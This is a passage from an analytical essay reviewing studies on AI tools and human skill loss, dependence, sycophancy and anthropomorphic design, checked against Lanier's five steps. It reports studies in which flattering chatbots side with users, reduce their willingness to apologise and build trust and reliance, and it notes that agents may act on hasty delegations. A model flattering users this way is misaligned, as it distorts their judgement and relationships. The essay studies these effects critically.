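In a comment on the study by Kosmyna's group, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raised several objections. They calculated that the study needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna's group had also run up to 1,000 analyses of the brain recordings without explaining clearly how they corrected for so many tests. A "significant connection" meant only that a link was stronger in one group than in another, so fewer such connections need not mean weaker brain activity overall. Participants in the fourth session were also returning to essay questions they had already answered, so practice may have affected the results.

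The small sample is a weaker objection to the quoting result, because 15 people against two is a very large difference. But the result may show only that people do not remember sentences they did not compose. As Stanković and colleagues point out, the search-engine group could quote as well as the group without tools, so outside help did not in itself impair memory. The study gives little reason to think that anyone became a worse writer, because showing that would require comparing each person's unaided writing before and after months of using ChatGPT.

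### Who decides not to learn?

Apart from the Polish study, most of this evidence concerns skills that people did not acquire. Maes's answer works if they were happy to do without those skills. But the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group had not made that choice. The researchers assigned them an assistant and encouraged them to work quickly, as an employer might.

Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT, makes a related point in a white paper summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. A finance director preparing for an earnings call may want to test her assumptions, but when she is tired at midnight she may just want 17 open decisions off her desk. An agent told to "clear the queue" acts on the second wish. Schrage proposes that people specify in advance which decisions an agent may make, and that the agent hold some proposed decisions for review, along with the reasons for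 them. His argument is theoretical, but it points to a gap in the comparison with the mechanic. Someone who delegates one small task at a time may give up a skill without ever deciding to, whereas a driver decides once that she doesn't care about engines.

The comparison also depends on the driver not having to inspect the repair. A programmer often has to check an agent's code and answer for it, so she cannot give up debugging as freely as a driver gives up engine repair.

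### Flattery and dependence

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues report two experiments in which 1,604 people considered a conflict with someone else. In one experiment, the conflict came from their own lives. People who received flattering chatbot replies that took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. One reason may be that these replies mentioned the other person less often. People who received them also rated the replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

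Shneiderman highlighted the finding that people became less willing to accept responsibility. This differs from the problem he raised in 1997, because these people avoided blame for their own conduct without shifting it onto a computer. The experiments measured what people said they would do after brief exposure to a flattering chatbot. They show why someone might return to one, but dependence would take longer to develop.

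*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), also co-written by Maes, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who saw the chatbot as a friend reported slightly more emotional dependence on it and less time with other people. Trust in the chatbot was more strongly linked to dependence. The researchers did not vary either attitude and offered these links as hypotheses. People who were already lonely might have been more likely both to see the chatbot as a friend and to depend on it.

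In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude for signs that they could weaken the user's judgement. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed a severe risk of this, but the rate was much higher in those about relationships or lifestyle. In some cases Claude wrote an entire personal message, and the user apparently sent it word for word.

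One in a thousand is a low rate, but a service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 1,000 severe cases daily. The potential for harm became more common over time, which could reflect changes in the model, its users or what they asked about. Sharma and colleagues judged transcripts, so they could not tell how many users were worse off. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. Together with Cheng's results, this is a good reason not to judge an assistant by its users' approval alone.

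### Should software say "I"?

Shneiderman defended his old position on human-like software in a 2023 exchange with Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, Muller argued that the part of a system people talk to could call itself "I", because that style of interaction seems to work for them. He cited the Programmer's Assistant, an IBM prototype with a human-like manner. He said none of its users took it for more than a "smart toaster", yet it was extremely helpful. Shneiderman objected to calling machines intelligent, and he reserved words such as "think" and "know" for people.

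He also objected to ChatGPT apologizing and using the word "I" when it refused requests. According to FlowingData, which quotes a *New York Times* report, he proposed a reply stating that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to answer such requests. His wording makes responsibility clearer because it names the company that made the decision. Muller's observation is reassuring about what people believe but less so about how they behave, since people in Nass's experiments were polite to computers while firmly denying that they were.

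*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. Making a chatbot more human-like led people to see it as more human but did not raise trust across the whole group. Brazilian participants trusted the human-like version more, wrote more to it and were more inclined to see it as a friend. The differences between groups came from exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation. Message length was also one of the measures of engagement, and people may have written longer messages only because the chatbot did.

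### How far the evidence reaches Lanier's five steps

| Lanier's step | Relevant evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She defers to the program | Some Claude users apparently sent its messages unchanged | Some support, though not for his explanation that people defer because a program is supposed to be smart |
| She sees it as like a person | Human-like design increased this | Supported, but trust did not generally rise with it |
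| She sees herself as like a computer | None of these studies measured this | Not tested |
| She limits herself to what it contains | Novice designers who used an image generator produced less varied work, in an experiment that *PAUSE* describes | Limited support, from one kind of task |
| She fits herself to its model of her | None of these studies tracked this | Not tested |

The essay study adds little to the fourth step because essays resembled one another within all three groups, not just the one that used ChatGPT.

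The studies of skill mostly don't fit Lanier's sequence, in which people first regard software as a person. The Polish software highlighted possible growths, but had no human-like manner and no model of the doctor using it. If it made doctors less observant, it could do so without their regarding it as a person. Bainbridge's account of operators who get out of practice explains that result more simply, and would apply equally to a tool Lanier approved of.

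Flattery poses a different problem for Lanier's argument. He expected people to limit themselves to match the program's picture of them. In Cheng's experiments, the chatbot adapted to users by endorsing what they had already done, and they became less willing to change.
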